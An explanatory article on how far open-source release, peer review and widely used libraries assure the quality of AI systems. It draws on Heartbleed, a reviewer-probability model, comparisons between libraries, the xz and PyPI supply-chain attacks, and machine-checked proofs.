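# Open-source release and peer-reviewed code as quality assurance for AI systems, and what partial releases leave unchecked

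## What an AI release can contain and how it might improve quality

Open-source release is the publication of software under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. The practice developed around ordinary programs such as the Linux operating system, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have extended it to their code, trained models and testing tools. Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, now offers more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Developers publish for many reasons, including reputation, recruitment and the wish to see others build on their work. They also hope to improve quality, since outsiders who can examine a system may find errors that its makers missed, and the makers will have to answer for them. How reasonable that hope is depends largely on which parts of the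 system are released, because a fault in one part often can't be detected by examining the others.

### The parts of an AI system

A hypothetical bank screens loan applications with a small model. A program turns each application form into numbers, the model uses the numbers to estimate the probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay), and the program refuses everyone above a cut-off. The bank also uses a language model to write the refusal letters. The table lists the parts of this system and, for each part, an invented fault whose cause an outsider could see only in that part.

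| Part | What it holds | A fault whose cause shows only there |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable instructions that the bank's programmers wrote | One line treats monthly income as yearly income |
| Dependencies | Packages by other people that the program needs in order to run | After an update, a package fills blank fields with zero instead of the average |
| Training data | Records of past loans from which the model learned | One branch recorded late repayments as defaults |
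| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, which determine most of its behaviour | A heavy penalty on one postcode that no programmer wrote |
| Configuration | Settings outside the code, such as the cut-off and on/off switches | A cut-off of 5% where the bank's policy is 15% |
| System prompt | Standing instructions to the language model, placed before the applicant's details | An instruction to leave out the right of appeal |
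| Test code | Programs that check the other parts | Tests that try only complete, well-formed applications |

Someone who only uses the system may notice that something is wrong in several of these cases, but finding the cause is harder. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law-review article by computer scientists and lawyers, points out that the source code of a machine-learning system exposes only the method of learning, not the decision rule learned from the data. A careful reader of the bank's code would find the training procedure but nothing about postcodes. The article also warns that changing the version of a single dependency can radically change what a line of code means, so a reader needs to know the exact package versions as well as the package names.

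Faults in a bank's test code hide faults elsewhere in its software, though they do not themselves cause a loan to be refused. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, observes that many developers write "mostly-positive" tests, which check what should happen when the input is correct and seldom what happens when it is not. Testing every possible input is impractical even for simple programs. A program that only adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and Wheeler calculates that trying them all on one ordinary processor would take about 1.35 × 10^22 years. Published tests are useful to outsiders partly because they show which cases the bank tried and which it did not.

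### Kinds of release

The bank could publish any selection of these parts. In an *open-weight release*, a developer publishes a model's weights for download, often without the training data or the training code. Outsiders could then run the loan model on invented applicants, measure the postcode penalty, and fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), but they could not learn how the penalty arose. In a *partial release*, the owner publishes some parts of a system and withholds others that affect its behaviour. Most open-weight releases are partial, and so is a release of source code without weights. A *full release* includes the code, weights, training data and training procedure.

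Unlike these terms, "open-source" describes what the licence permits. The bank could release all of its own code under an open-source licence and still have released only part of its loan system. Even with a full release of the model, an outsider would not know the cut-off the bank is using this week or the system prompt used to generate its letters.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study of how governments and companies handle open-weight models, finds that "open" and "open-source" often overstate how transparent an advanced model is, because many releases leave out the training data or part of the code. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes openness as a spectrum along which developers choose what to disclose. It also notes that scholars have coined the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open while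 withholding the components outsiders would need to examine it properly.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition. It carries over the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share, and then lists what a developer must supply so that people can exercise them:

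- *Data information*: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale.
- *Code*: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data and the code for validation and testing.
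- *Parameters*: the weights and other configuration settings of the model.

The same rule applies to anything that a developer offers as "open source weights". Weights alone do not qualify.

The definition does not always require developers to release the training data, a choice that critics still dispute. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a developer must share any data it legally can, but may substitute a detailed description for data such as medical records. The bank's loan model could therefore qualify while its customers' records stayed private. An outsider would learn from the description that branch staff had assigned the "default" labels, but not that one branch had assigned them wrongly.

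When volunteers tried the draft definition on existing models, OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the non-profit EleutherAI passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that did not. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certificates and that it will not review individual AI systems. A developer who meets the definition has made the materials available, but anyone else may not have examined them. Two years on, version 1.0 still stands, but its future is under discussion. The initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings on the definition in November, three months after Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* put forward another framework for openness.

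### Three things called peer review

Defenders of published code often add that it is peer-reviewed, meaning competent people other than its author have examined it. The term covers three rather different activities.

Inside a software project, one member proposes a change and another reads it before it goes in. The reviewer usually knows the program well but sees mainly the lines that are changing, and there may be only one reviewer. Journal review comes from outside the project. Referees judge a paper, and at some journals its code, once and in the submitted version, mainly to decide whether the results support the claims. Wide use also tests software, without anyone having to read the code. Thousands of people run a package, some of them hit a failure, and a few of those report it. Developers who call a library "peer-tested" generally mean this kind of testing.

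Each activity tends to catch different faults. A colleague reading the bank's code has a fair chance of noticing that a monthly figure has gone into a yearly field. A journal referee might spot that the bank measured its model's accuracy on the same loans it had learned from. Wide use exposes only the faults that ordinary use triggers and users recognise. Users complain when correct input gives wrong output, as Wheeler notes, but most never test incorrect input. Faults in a decision model can also be harder to recognise than a crash, because an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses receives a letter that looks like every other refusal. Wide use is therefore good evidence that a package runs on ordinary data, but much weaker evidence that its numbers are right.

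### The quality argument, premise by premise

For publication to make a system better by way of outside scrutiny, five things have to happen:

1. The part that contains the fault is public.
2. Competent people look at it.
3. They report what they find.
4. The owner repairs it.
5. Users receive the repair.

Each of these steps is plausible, but all five must succeed. If the bank's error is in an unpublished cut-off, for example, the number of people who read its code makes no difference. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, given that the steps before it did, all five succeed for about 59% of faults (0.9^5).

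The best-known statement of the optimistic view comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997): "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond, a programmer, had run an open-source project called fetchmail to test how volunteers were building Linux, with frequent releases to a large circle of users who also worked on the code. He named the sentence Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. In a longer and more careful version, reproduced in a set of university course notes on the
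 book, a large enough base of testers and co-developers means that "almost every problem will be characterized quickly" and somebody will find the fix obvious. This version covers almost every problem rather than all bugs, and it requires people who are already testing and developing the program, a condition that was dropped as the slogan spread. It makes no claim about people who could look at the code but do not.

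The Heartbleed vulnerability, discovered in 2014, showed what can happen without adequate review. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and much of the web depended on it. OpenSSL's Heartbeat feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, stating its length, and asking for the message back. The code never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single word, state a length of several thousand characters, and get back the word along with whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly passwords or encryption keys. According to Wheeler, the error belonged to a well-known class and took only a few lines to fix.

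The faulty code had been through peer review in the first of the senses above. Schneier (2014) recounts in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that a German graduate student working on OpenSSL as an unpaid volunteer made the mistake, and a British consultant approved the change. Digital Trends dates the submission to New Year's Eve 2011. Anyone could read the code for the next two years, and thousands of large companies used the library, but Schneier writes that none took the time to review the code. Few people were responsible for checking it. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counted eleven developers, one of them full-time, and $2,000 in donations over a year.

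Schneier's "no one" is a little too strong, because automated tools routinely examined OpenSSL, though they missed the fault. A team at Google under Neel Mehta found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Raymond would have predicted such a discovery, but sooner. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the fault independently on 2 April by fuzz testing, which means feeding malformed input to a running program. Fuzz testing does not need published source code, so only the first discovery clearly owes anything to openness.

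Heartbleed is therefore consistent with Raymond's careful version but seriously undermines the popular one. Publishing OpenSSL's code let anyone inspect it but gave nobody a reason to. Funding changed that, and by late 2015 an industry fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, was paying for two full-time OpenSSL developers, as OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed* reported.

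The later premises did not fully hold either. The owner repaired the library quickly, but the repair protected each server only once its operator installed it. Four large network monitors recorded no Heartbleed attack before the public announcement on 7 April. Wheeler lists among the consequences a breach at Community Health Systems, an American hospital company, that affected an estimated 4.5 million patients. If the monitors' records are representative, much of the harm came after a repair existed.

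### How many reviewers are enough

A small calculation shows both what is right in Raymond's claim and where it breaks. Suppose that each person who reviews a program has a probability *p* of finding a particular fault, and that the reviewers work independently. Then *n* reviewers all miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *p* be 0.02, a figure chosen for illustration. Three reviewers, which is more than most changes get, all miss the fault with probability 0.98^3, or about 94%. A hundred reviewers all miss it with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. The eyeballs argument is right that many reviewers can be quite effective together even if each is almost useless alone. But the group has to be large. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% takes 149 reviewers who all actually read the part with the fault in it, and download counts don't measure how many people do that.

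The weak point is the word "independently". Suppose now that faults come in two equally common types. Half are of a type that no reviewer in this crowd would recognise, perhaps because all of them learned the same habits. The other half are easier than before, and each reviewer finds them with probability 0.04. The average reviewer still finds the average fault with probability 0.02, so nothing has changed from the point of view of one person. Three reviewers miss a fault 94% of the time, as before. But a hundred reviewers now miss it with probability

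0.5 + 0.5 × 0.96^100 ≈ 0.51,

instead of 0.13, and a thousand do hardly better. The shared blind spot sets a floor that no number of extra readers can lower. The result does not depend on this extreme example. Whenever some faults are harder for everyone than others, the true chance that a large group misses a fault is higher than the formula gives for the average *p*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is a convex function of *p*: the hard faults add more to the misses than the easy ones take away.

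Three commercial tools that look for errors in source code, Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar, would all have missed the Heartbleed fault in OpenSSL in normal use. Wheeler's explanation is that such tools take shortcuts to finish in a reasonable time, and OpenSSL's code was so convoluted that the shortcuts failed. Because the three tools shared this weakness, running all of them was little better than running one. A free research tool, CQual++, did detect the fault, according to a user at a government laboratory who also called it rather difficult to run and interpret. In this case, one different tool was more useful than several similar ones. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise would not have helped either, because the fault was a missing check and such measurements can only flag existing lines that no test has reached.

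Two more things raise the real figure. The probability *p* may fall as the crowd grows, if each reader assumes that the others have already checked. It also falls sharply when someone has hidden the fault on purpose. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest for malicious code that passes visual inspection. They also mention Juniper's NetScreen security devices, in which a back door (a concealed way in) went undetected for years despite considerable expert review.

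### The accountability argument

Another argument for publication is that it supports accountability, the ability of others to demand explanations from a system's owner and to impose consequences. This argument holds even if outsiders never find a bug. An applicant whom a bank has refused may want to know what the rule was, whether it was applied to everyone, and whether it is lawful. The answers can be troubling even when the program works exactly as intended.

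Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code, though it seems the natural remedy, is often neither sufficient nor necessary. They note that most applicants cannot read code, and that experts frequently fail to predict from it what a program will do. An applicant who understands the published rule may still wonder whether the bank used it on her file. A system that learns continuously may have changed its rule before anyone finishes reading the code. If a lottery program draws random numbers, an official can rerun it until a favoured name comes up, and neither the code nor the result will look any different.

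Kroll and colleagues also use cryptography to argue that disclosing the rule isn't necessary. Before the first application arrives, the bank could publish a *commitment* to its rule, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the rule but that the bank cannot later match to a different one. After each decision, it could supply a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The applicant could then verify that the committed rule produced her result without seeing the rule. They call this procedural regularity, meaning that the owner fixed the rules in advance and applied them consistently. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee fair rules, since a bank could consistently apply an unjust postcode penalty.

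They offer further techniques for building fairness into the rule itself. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. If the bank's past lending was discriminatory, its records will be too, and even a faultless program will learn from them. The objection applies equally to the expectation that publishing the code will expose discrimination.

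Ananny and Crawford, two scholars of media and technology, dispute the idea that being able to see a system means being able to govern it. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018) they list ten limits of transparency, two of which bear directly on released code. The first is that people with full access to a system may still not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. The second is that understanding a system may not give people the power to change it. Exposure works through shame or sanctions, so an owner who is immune to both can carry on openly. Their example is the trade in personal data, which has so far withstood calls for openness. An owner can even hide something important by releasing so much material that people are unlikely to find it.

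Owners still cannot plead ignorance of their own systems. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the idea that software is a mystery beyond anyone's control and holds that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. According to the earlier article, choosing to use a system that nobody can interpret is itself a design decision, and the bank can answer for that decision whether or not it can explain the weights. Accountability does, however, require someone to answer to. The subtitle of Kemper and Kolkman (2019), *Transparent to whom*, is "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

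Releasing code helps outsiders *audit* a system, which means examining it against stated criteria. They can do this without seeing inside it, for instance by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. Kroll and colleagues rank this black-box method as the least powerful available, because it reveals little about untested inputs or why two results differ. An auditor who can also see the code can run all the same tests and choose better ones. If the code handles incomes below a certain threshold separately, she knows to test on both sides of it. Publication by itself doesn't compel the bank to do anything, but it helps a regulator, a court or a newspaper ask much better questions.

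Releases also have three recurring drawbacks. First, people can misuse a published model, and Özcan and colleagues stress that a developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. How much harm a release adds beyond what is already possible without it, its *marginal risk*, is a separate question. Second, people who know how a system works can game it, as when tax cheats learn which signs trigger an inspection and avoid them. Third, a release can expose trade secrets, such as a lender's formula for predicting who will repay.

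## Relying on widely used machine-learning libraries

The hypothetical bank would almost certainly use an existing library for the mathematics of its loan model rather than program it itself. It might install scikit-learn, a free library of standard statistical learning methods for the programming language Python, or PyTorch, which developers use to build and train neural networks. The bank's programmers would write perhaps a hundred lines to load the loan records, choose a method and call the library's training routine, so other people would have written nearly all the code that runs.

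Using a widely used library saves time and can also improve quality, because formulas that look simple on paper can fail on a computer. Many models turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With scores of 1,000 and 1,001, the textbook formula gives no usable answer, because e^1000 is larger than the largest number that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can hold. Mature libraries first subtract the highest score from every score, which leaves the probabilities mathematically unchanged. The computer then has to calculate only e^−1 and e^0, which lead to probabilities of about 0.27 and 0.73. If the bank's programmers wrote the formula themselves, they might not discover the problem until an unusual application came in.

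Sharing code also spreads its errors. An error in the bank's own routine would affect only that bank, while one in scikit-learn could affect thousands of organisations. They could not find it by comparing their results, because they would all be running the same code.

### How a library project checks a change

A scikit-learn user who finds that a routine mishandles blank fields can report the problem and propose a correction on the project's public page on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Servers then run the project's tests on the altered code under several operating systems and with several versions of the packages it depends on. Two core developers normally have to approve a change before it goes in. The project is stricter about entirely new methods, and generally considers only those that have been in print for at least three years and have at least 200 citations. PyTorch instead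 has named maintainers for each part of the library, and it also runs its tests on graphics processors. If a change causes failures after it has gone in, the maintainers can remove it.

Approved changes are included in the next release. Scikit-learn's developers publish a trial version first, then the final one, then small corrective releases as users report faults. Since the discussion is public, an outsider can usually find out who approved a line of code and what objections others raised. This process involves more scrutiny than most companies give their own code, and more than OpenSSL's faulty Heartbeat code received.

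Automated tests have a particular weakness in machine learning. A test of a sorting routine can compare the result with the correct order, but nobody knows in advance what the correct loan model is. Developers therefore test properties that any correct version should have, such as producing the same model when trained twice on the same data with the same random numbers. A fault that leaves the output plausible can get past all these tests.

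In *The bug that taught me more about PyTorch than years of using it* (2025), Elana Simon describes a model that stopped improving during training. She at first blamed her own settings, but the cause was a bug in PyTorch's code for the graphics processors in Apple computers. Two operations calculated the right adjustment to the weights but failed to store it when the numbers had a certain layout in memory. As a result, part of her network never changed during training, and no error message appeared. The bug was already fixed in a newer version of PyTorch, but she was using an older one.

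### Why people trust a library

*Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) presents ten European case studies of organisations that use AI, including a municipality, health insurers and an agricultural company. Many of the 42 people interviewed in 2018 named the technological robustness of their AI as one of the main ways to ensure its use was ethical and safe. The technical measures they described, such as encryption, removing names from records and hiring outsiders to try to break in, all served data protection. None of these would reveal an error in a library's arithmetic. The organisations with the most technical expertise, especially in computer security, were more cautious about technical solutions.

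According to the same interviews, companies might not want to be fully transparent about their code and algorithms, to protect their intellectual property and to stop people from gaming the system. One suggestion was to publish codes of conduct and general principles while keeping the details of particular processes private, but outsiders could not test anything with those documents alone.

*I inherently just trust that it works* (Song, Sarathy and colleagues, 2024) examines trust in libraries for *differential privacy*, a method of publishing statistics about a group while hiding what any one member contributed. The library adds random noise to each result, and the noise must be large enough to cover the biggest difference that one person's data could make (the *sensitivity*). Adding too little noise is a serious fault, but the output still looks normal.

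The researchers first interviewed five developers of such libraries, who worked on projects at Google, IBM, Tumult Labs and OpenDP, a community project led by Harvard. They then watched 17 data analysts (ten graduate researchers and seven software developers) use a library that was new to them. Eight used OpenDP and nine used IBM's Diffprivlib. In 75-minute sessions, the analysts sketched how they thought such a library worked, read its documentation, and then calculated a private average of the incomes in an invented dataset. Those who had time also made a private histogram of ages.

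| Calculating the private average | OpenDP (8 people) | Diffprivlib (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of error messages | 7.3 | 1.5 |
| Average time | 18.4 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Correct at the first attempt | 8 | 3 |

Diffprivlib was much more pleasant to use but produced many more wrong answers. To limit how much one person can affect the result, the user has to state the lowest and highest possible income. If the user does not, OpenDP stops with an error. Diffprivlib takes the limits from the private data, which leaks information about the people in it, and prints a warning with the result. Five of the nine Diffprivlib users triggered this warning. Two did not notice it until a researcher pointed it out, and some of the less experienced analysts misunderstood or downplayed it. The six who got the average wrong realised it only after the researchers prompted them.

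Another part of the task tested whether analysts would notice a fault in the library itself. They calculated the average income for two altered copies of the data. The researchers had deleted some of the incomes from one copy and replaced the same incomes with blanks in the other. Diffprivlib has a separate function for data with blanks, which leaves the blanks out of the average but includes them in the count it uses to set the noise.

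If incomes lie between *L* and *U*, one person can change the average of *n* incomes by at most (*U* − *L*)/*n*, and the noise must be proportional to that maximum. Suppose 400 of a table's 1,000 rows are blank. The noise should be proportional to (*U* − *L*)/600, but the function uses (*U* − *L*)/1,000, so it adds only 60% as much noise as it should. Under a privacy guarantee with parameter ε, changing one person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely. A user who asks for ε = 1, or a factor of about 2.7, actually gets ε = 1,000/600 ≈ 1.67, or a factor of about 5.3.

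None of the nine analysts noticed the discrepancy when they first ran the code. They saw it only after running the researchers' program, which repeated the calculation many times and plotted the results. Some still trusted the function. Two people opened the library's source code to look for the cause, and one of them, who had more experience with differential privacy, found it.

The analysts' reasons for trust help explain this. Most said that open source code made them more willing to trust a library, and several wanted to be able to read it. Others mentioned the documentation's links to research papers, although nobody followed them. The support of an institution such as Harvard reassured some. Two researchers trusted OpenDP more because its documentation lists its known weaknesses. This seems to me the best of these reasons, because it at least gives the user something to check.

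Song and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and 17 people in short sessions cannot show how often analysts check code in their own work. But the participants came from a mailing list for people interested in differential privacy and were probably better equipped than most users to find the fault. Two of the five developers said that outsiders had helped them spot bugs and check algorithms. A few expert readers do find errors in open libraries, while most users assume that someone has already checked the code because anyone can read it.

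### Sound libraries that give different answers

Two libraries can both be free of faults and still give different results for the same calculation. The numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 have an average of 5, and the squares of their distances from it add up to 32. To find the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers are spread, a library divides 32 by either the count or one less than the count, then takes the square root. By default, NumPy, which does the arithmetic for much of Python's scientific software, divides by the count, 8, and gets 2.00, while the table-handling library pandas divides by 7 and gets 2.14.

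Dividing by 8 gives the spread of these eight numbers, while dividing by 7 is the usual way to estimate the spread of a larger population they were sampled from. Numbers in a sample lie closer to their own average than to the population's, so dividing by 8 would on average underestimate the population's squared spread.

The choice can change a decision. If the bank has a human check every figure at least two standard deviations above the average, the 9 is checked under NumPy's default, which puts it exactly two standard deviations above 5, but not under pandas' default, which puts it only 1.87 above. The gap between the libraries' results shrinks as the data grow and is about 0.05% for a thousand numbers. Both libraries document their defaults, but a programmer who moves a calculation from one to the other without reading about them gets no warning.

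Differences between complete learning methods can be far larger. *Do Not Take It for Granted* (Moussa and Sarro, 2022) compared scikit-learn with the R library caret and the Java library Weka on predicting how many hours of work a software project would take. The study used four common methods, all deterministic (involving no chance), and five datasets of 48 to 499 past projects each. Every prediction was tested on a project left out of the training data. The researchers ran the methods once with each library's default settings and once after a systematic search for better ones.

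Each of the 105 cases compares two libraries on one method and one dataset. The predictions differed in 100 of them (95%), though that count includes small differences. The five agreements were all between scikit-learn and caret on linear regression, the simplest of the four methods. With default settings, the average error per project differed by at least 1,000 hours in 22% of the comparisons. One of the largest gaps was for a decision tree, which predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the data. On one dataset, its average error was about 7,565 hours with scikit-learn and 4,486 with caret.

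The choice of library also affected which method seemed best. With default settings, scikit-learn and caret ranked the nearest-neighbours method first overall and support vector regression third, while Weka ranked them the other way round. Moussa and Sarro found that 51% of 117 earlier papers on the same prediction task did not name the library they used.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from settings that users never see. No setting had the same default in all three libraries. The nearest-neighbours method, for example, predicts a project's hours from the most similar past projects. Scikit-learn uses five of these by default, and Weka uses one. Suppose the five most similar projects took 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,400 and 2,600 hours, in order of similarity. Weka would predict 900 hours, and scikit-learn would predict the average of all five, 1,400 hours. Some settings were not in the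 public list of options. Caret's support vector method uses a rule for when to stop calculating that is ten times looser than the default in the other two libraries, and users can change it only by editing the source code.

Some of these comparisons are not like with like. REPTree, the decision tree that the study took from Weka, trims its branches after growing them, which scikit-learn's decision tree does not do by default. So the 95% is not an error rate, and the study does not show that any of the libraries is faulty. It does show that "we used a standard, peer-tested library" does not fully describe a calculation. Anyone who wants to reproduce a result or audit a system needs to know the library, its version and every setting that affects the answer, including defaults left unchanged.

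### Faulty copies of published methods

Sometimes a version of a well-known method is wrong. Balázs Hidasi and Ádám Czapp examined six versions of GRU4Rec, an algorithm that recommends products from a visitor's recent clicks, written by other programmers. They reported in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility* (2023) that all six had errors or lacked features of the original. On public datasets, the worst lost nearly all of the original's accuracy. Hidasi co-invented GRU4Rec and has an interest in defending his own program, but it is the natural standard for copies that carry its name. A researcher who tested a new algorithm against one of the bad copies would have beaten it easily without learning whether the new algorithm was better than the original.

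Max Grusky found a similar problem in the software that scores text. ROUGE is a family of measures that compare a machine's summary with a human one by counting the words and phrases they share. In *Rogue Scores* (2023), Grusky reviewed more than two thousand papers that used it and tested the packages that calculate it. Many popular packages gave scores that differed from those of the original program, and he concluded that thousands of papers had relied on such packages. Because authors seldom name their scoring software, readers usually cannot tell which published scores are wrong. (Errors in the test questions themselves are a separate problem with AI benchmarks.)

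Both studies are now three years old, and programmers may have repaired individual packages since. Even when a package is widely used, people are slow to notice the kind of fault these studies describe, because a bad copy of GRU4Rec still produces recommendations and a bad ROUGE package still produces a number between 0 and 1. Users would have to run the original alongside to see the difference. Moussa and Sarro recommend that library developers routinely test each method against existing versions of it elsewhere.

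### What a sound library cannot detect

Even a perfect library will not correct errors in the data its user supplies. If one of the bank's branches recorded late repayments as defaults, scikit-learn will fit a model to those records just as it would to correct ones, because it cannot check them against what happened to the loans.

Scikit-learn's documentation contains an example of misuse. It starts with 200 cases, each with 10,000 columns of random numbers and a random label, so no valid method can do better than a coin toss. The analyst first picks the columns that seem most closely related to the labels, using all 200 cases, and only then sets some cases aside for testing. The resulting model gets about 76% of the test cases right because the analyst used those cases to choose the columns. If the analyst sets the test cases aside first, the accuracy falls to about 50%. Every library function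 works correctly in both versions. A reviewer would find the mistake only in the analyst's own few lines of code, which the library's thousands of users have never tested.

### Malicious code in trusted packages

Everything so far assumes that the people who write a library mean well. The best-known counterexample is xz Utils, a small set of file-compression tools found on nearly every Linux system and used by Python to read some compressed files. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021. Over about two years, Jia Tan did useful work and became a maintainer, while other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained that the existing maintainer was too slow. The versions that Jia Tan released in February and March 2024 contained a back door. It would have let anyone with the right key run commands on certain servers through SSH, the standard program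 for remote login.

The attacker hid most of the malicious code in xz in files that looked like test data. A short script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, so a volunteer who read only the repository would have missed a necessary part of the attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer and using too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first malicious release. The affected versions had reached the test editions of Debian, Fedora and several other Linux systems, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

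Freund's discovery is a strong point in favour of open software, because he could follow the problem through other people's code without asking permission. It was also lucky, since he was measuring speed rather than reviewing xz, and a slightly more efficient back door might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Attacks on AI packages have usually been cruder and shorter. In December 2024, attackers got malicious code into Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. They submitted a proposal whose branch name (the label for a line of development) contained commands, and the project's automated build system ran them without anyone having to approve the change. Two releases on 4 and 5 December installed a program that used the victim's computer to generate cryptocurrency. Users noticed that the package on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, contained code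 that was not in the GitHub repository, and some found that Google's Colab service had flagged their accounts for abuse. The first release was available for about twelve hours and the second for about one. Two days later, the attackers used a stolen access key that was still valid to publish two more malicious releases. Anyone who installed or updated the package while these releases were available was exposed.

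LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many companies' language models through one interface, suffered a more dangerous attack in March 2026. Two malicious releases collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets from the computers that installed them. According to the project, the attackers probably obtained its publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner used in its automated builds, which they had compromised earlier. One victim noticed the attack because a bug made the malicious code start so many copies of itself that his computer ran out of memory. LiteLLM was on his computer only because another tool had installed it as a dependency. PyPI blocked the releases within hours, but LiteLLM is downloaded millions of times a day, so even a short exposure could affect many people.

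### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to lock the version of every dependency. The bank keeps a file listing each package, its exact version and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents, and the installation fails if a downloaded file does not match. This prevents new malicious releases from being installed automatically, but it also blocks repairs. Someone therefore has to decide when to update, because a bank that never changes its list will accumulate known faults, like the one in Simon's older version of PyTorch.

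A digital signature proves only who published a file or which build system produced it. This is good protection against a stolen password or a tampered download, but it would not have helped with xz, where the attacker was a legitimate maintainer. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases had valid certificates of origin because the project's real build system had produced them. The later two had none, which helped investigators work out what had happened.

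Many organisations also keep a complete list of the packages in their software, known as a *software bill of materials*. The list doesn't prevent problems, but it makes responding to them much faster. On the day of the LiteLLM announcement, a company with an up-to-date list could find out in minutes whether its software included the package, even as a dependency of another package.

The fourth defence is to wait before installing new releases. With a one-week delay, the bank would have avoided all the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which others discovered within hours, but not xz, which went undetected for five weeks. Waiting also delays urgent security repairs, so the policy needs exceptions for them. If everyone waited, fewer problems would come to light in the first week, although automated scanners and researchers would still find some. I would recommend a delay to most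 organisations, because it takes little effort and most of these attacks are short.

### Who answers for the code

All of these defences depend on someone maintaining the package and responding to reports. Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone for years. When people complained in 2022 that he was slow, he replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The attack worked partly because he needed competent help and the attacker offered it.

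Scikit-learn and PyTorch are much better off because companies pay some of their developers, but they depend on smaller packages that may lack such support. AI-generated text has added to maintainers' work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying cash rewards for security reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports written with AI. Each took very little time to send, but a volunteer needed much longer to refute it. Having more people examine the code can reduce the quality of review if most of what they report is wrong.

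Users have little legal recourse against maintainers. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 exclude the developers' liability (Bartsch, Lother and colleagues, 2024, *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability*), so legal responsibility passes to the organisation that builds a system with the code. Maintainers do not have to fix a fault that a bank reports, and if the fault leads the bank to refuse the wrong people, the bank is responsible.

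Bartsch and colleagues interviewed 26 contributors to open-source AI projects about whether they feel accountable for their work. Many do, for personal reasons and depending on how closely they are involved in the project. A stronger sense of accountability went with better code, in the developers' own estimation, but it also made them less willing to take part. Imposing stricter duties on volunteers might therefore improve each contribution but leave the project with fewer people to review it. Paying maintainers, as industry did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed, avoids that trade-off. It seems fair for the money to come from the organisations that carry the liability and save the cost of writing the code.

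### Machine-checked proofs

Public source code also allows *formal verification*, which gives much stronger assurance than review or testing. Someone states precisely what a program must do, then proves mathematically that it does so for every permitted input. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step. This work used to be extremely labour-intensive. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that the company's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

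The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continually runs fuzz tests on open-source software. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, since the number of inputs of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The researchers wrote each test's expectation as a mathematical statement that the compiled test program finishes normally on every input below this size, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the statements cover 239 test programs and that the work took a few weeks. Heartbleed was a memory error, so a proof of this kind covering OpenSSL's Heartbeat code would have ruled it out.

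No human will ever read all the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly. At least for the property in question, it removes the weakness in the eyeballs argument that reviewers share blind spots, because the result no longer depends on anyone noticing errors in the proof.

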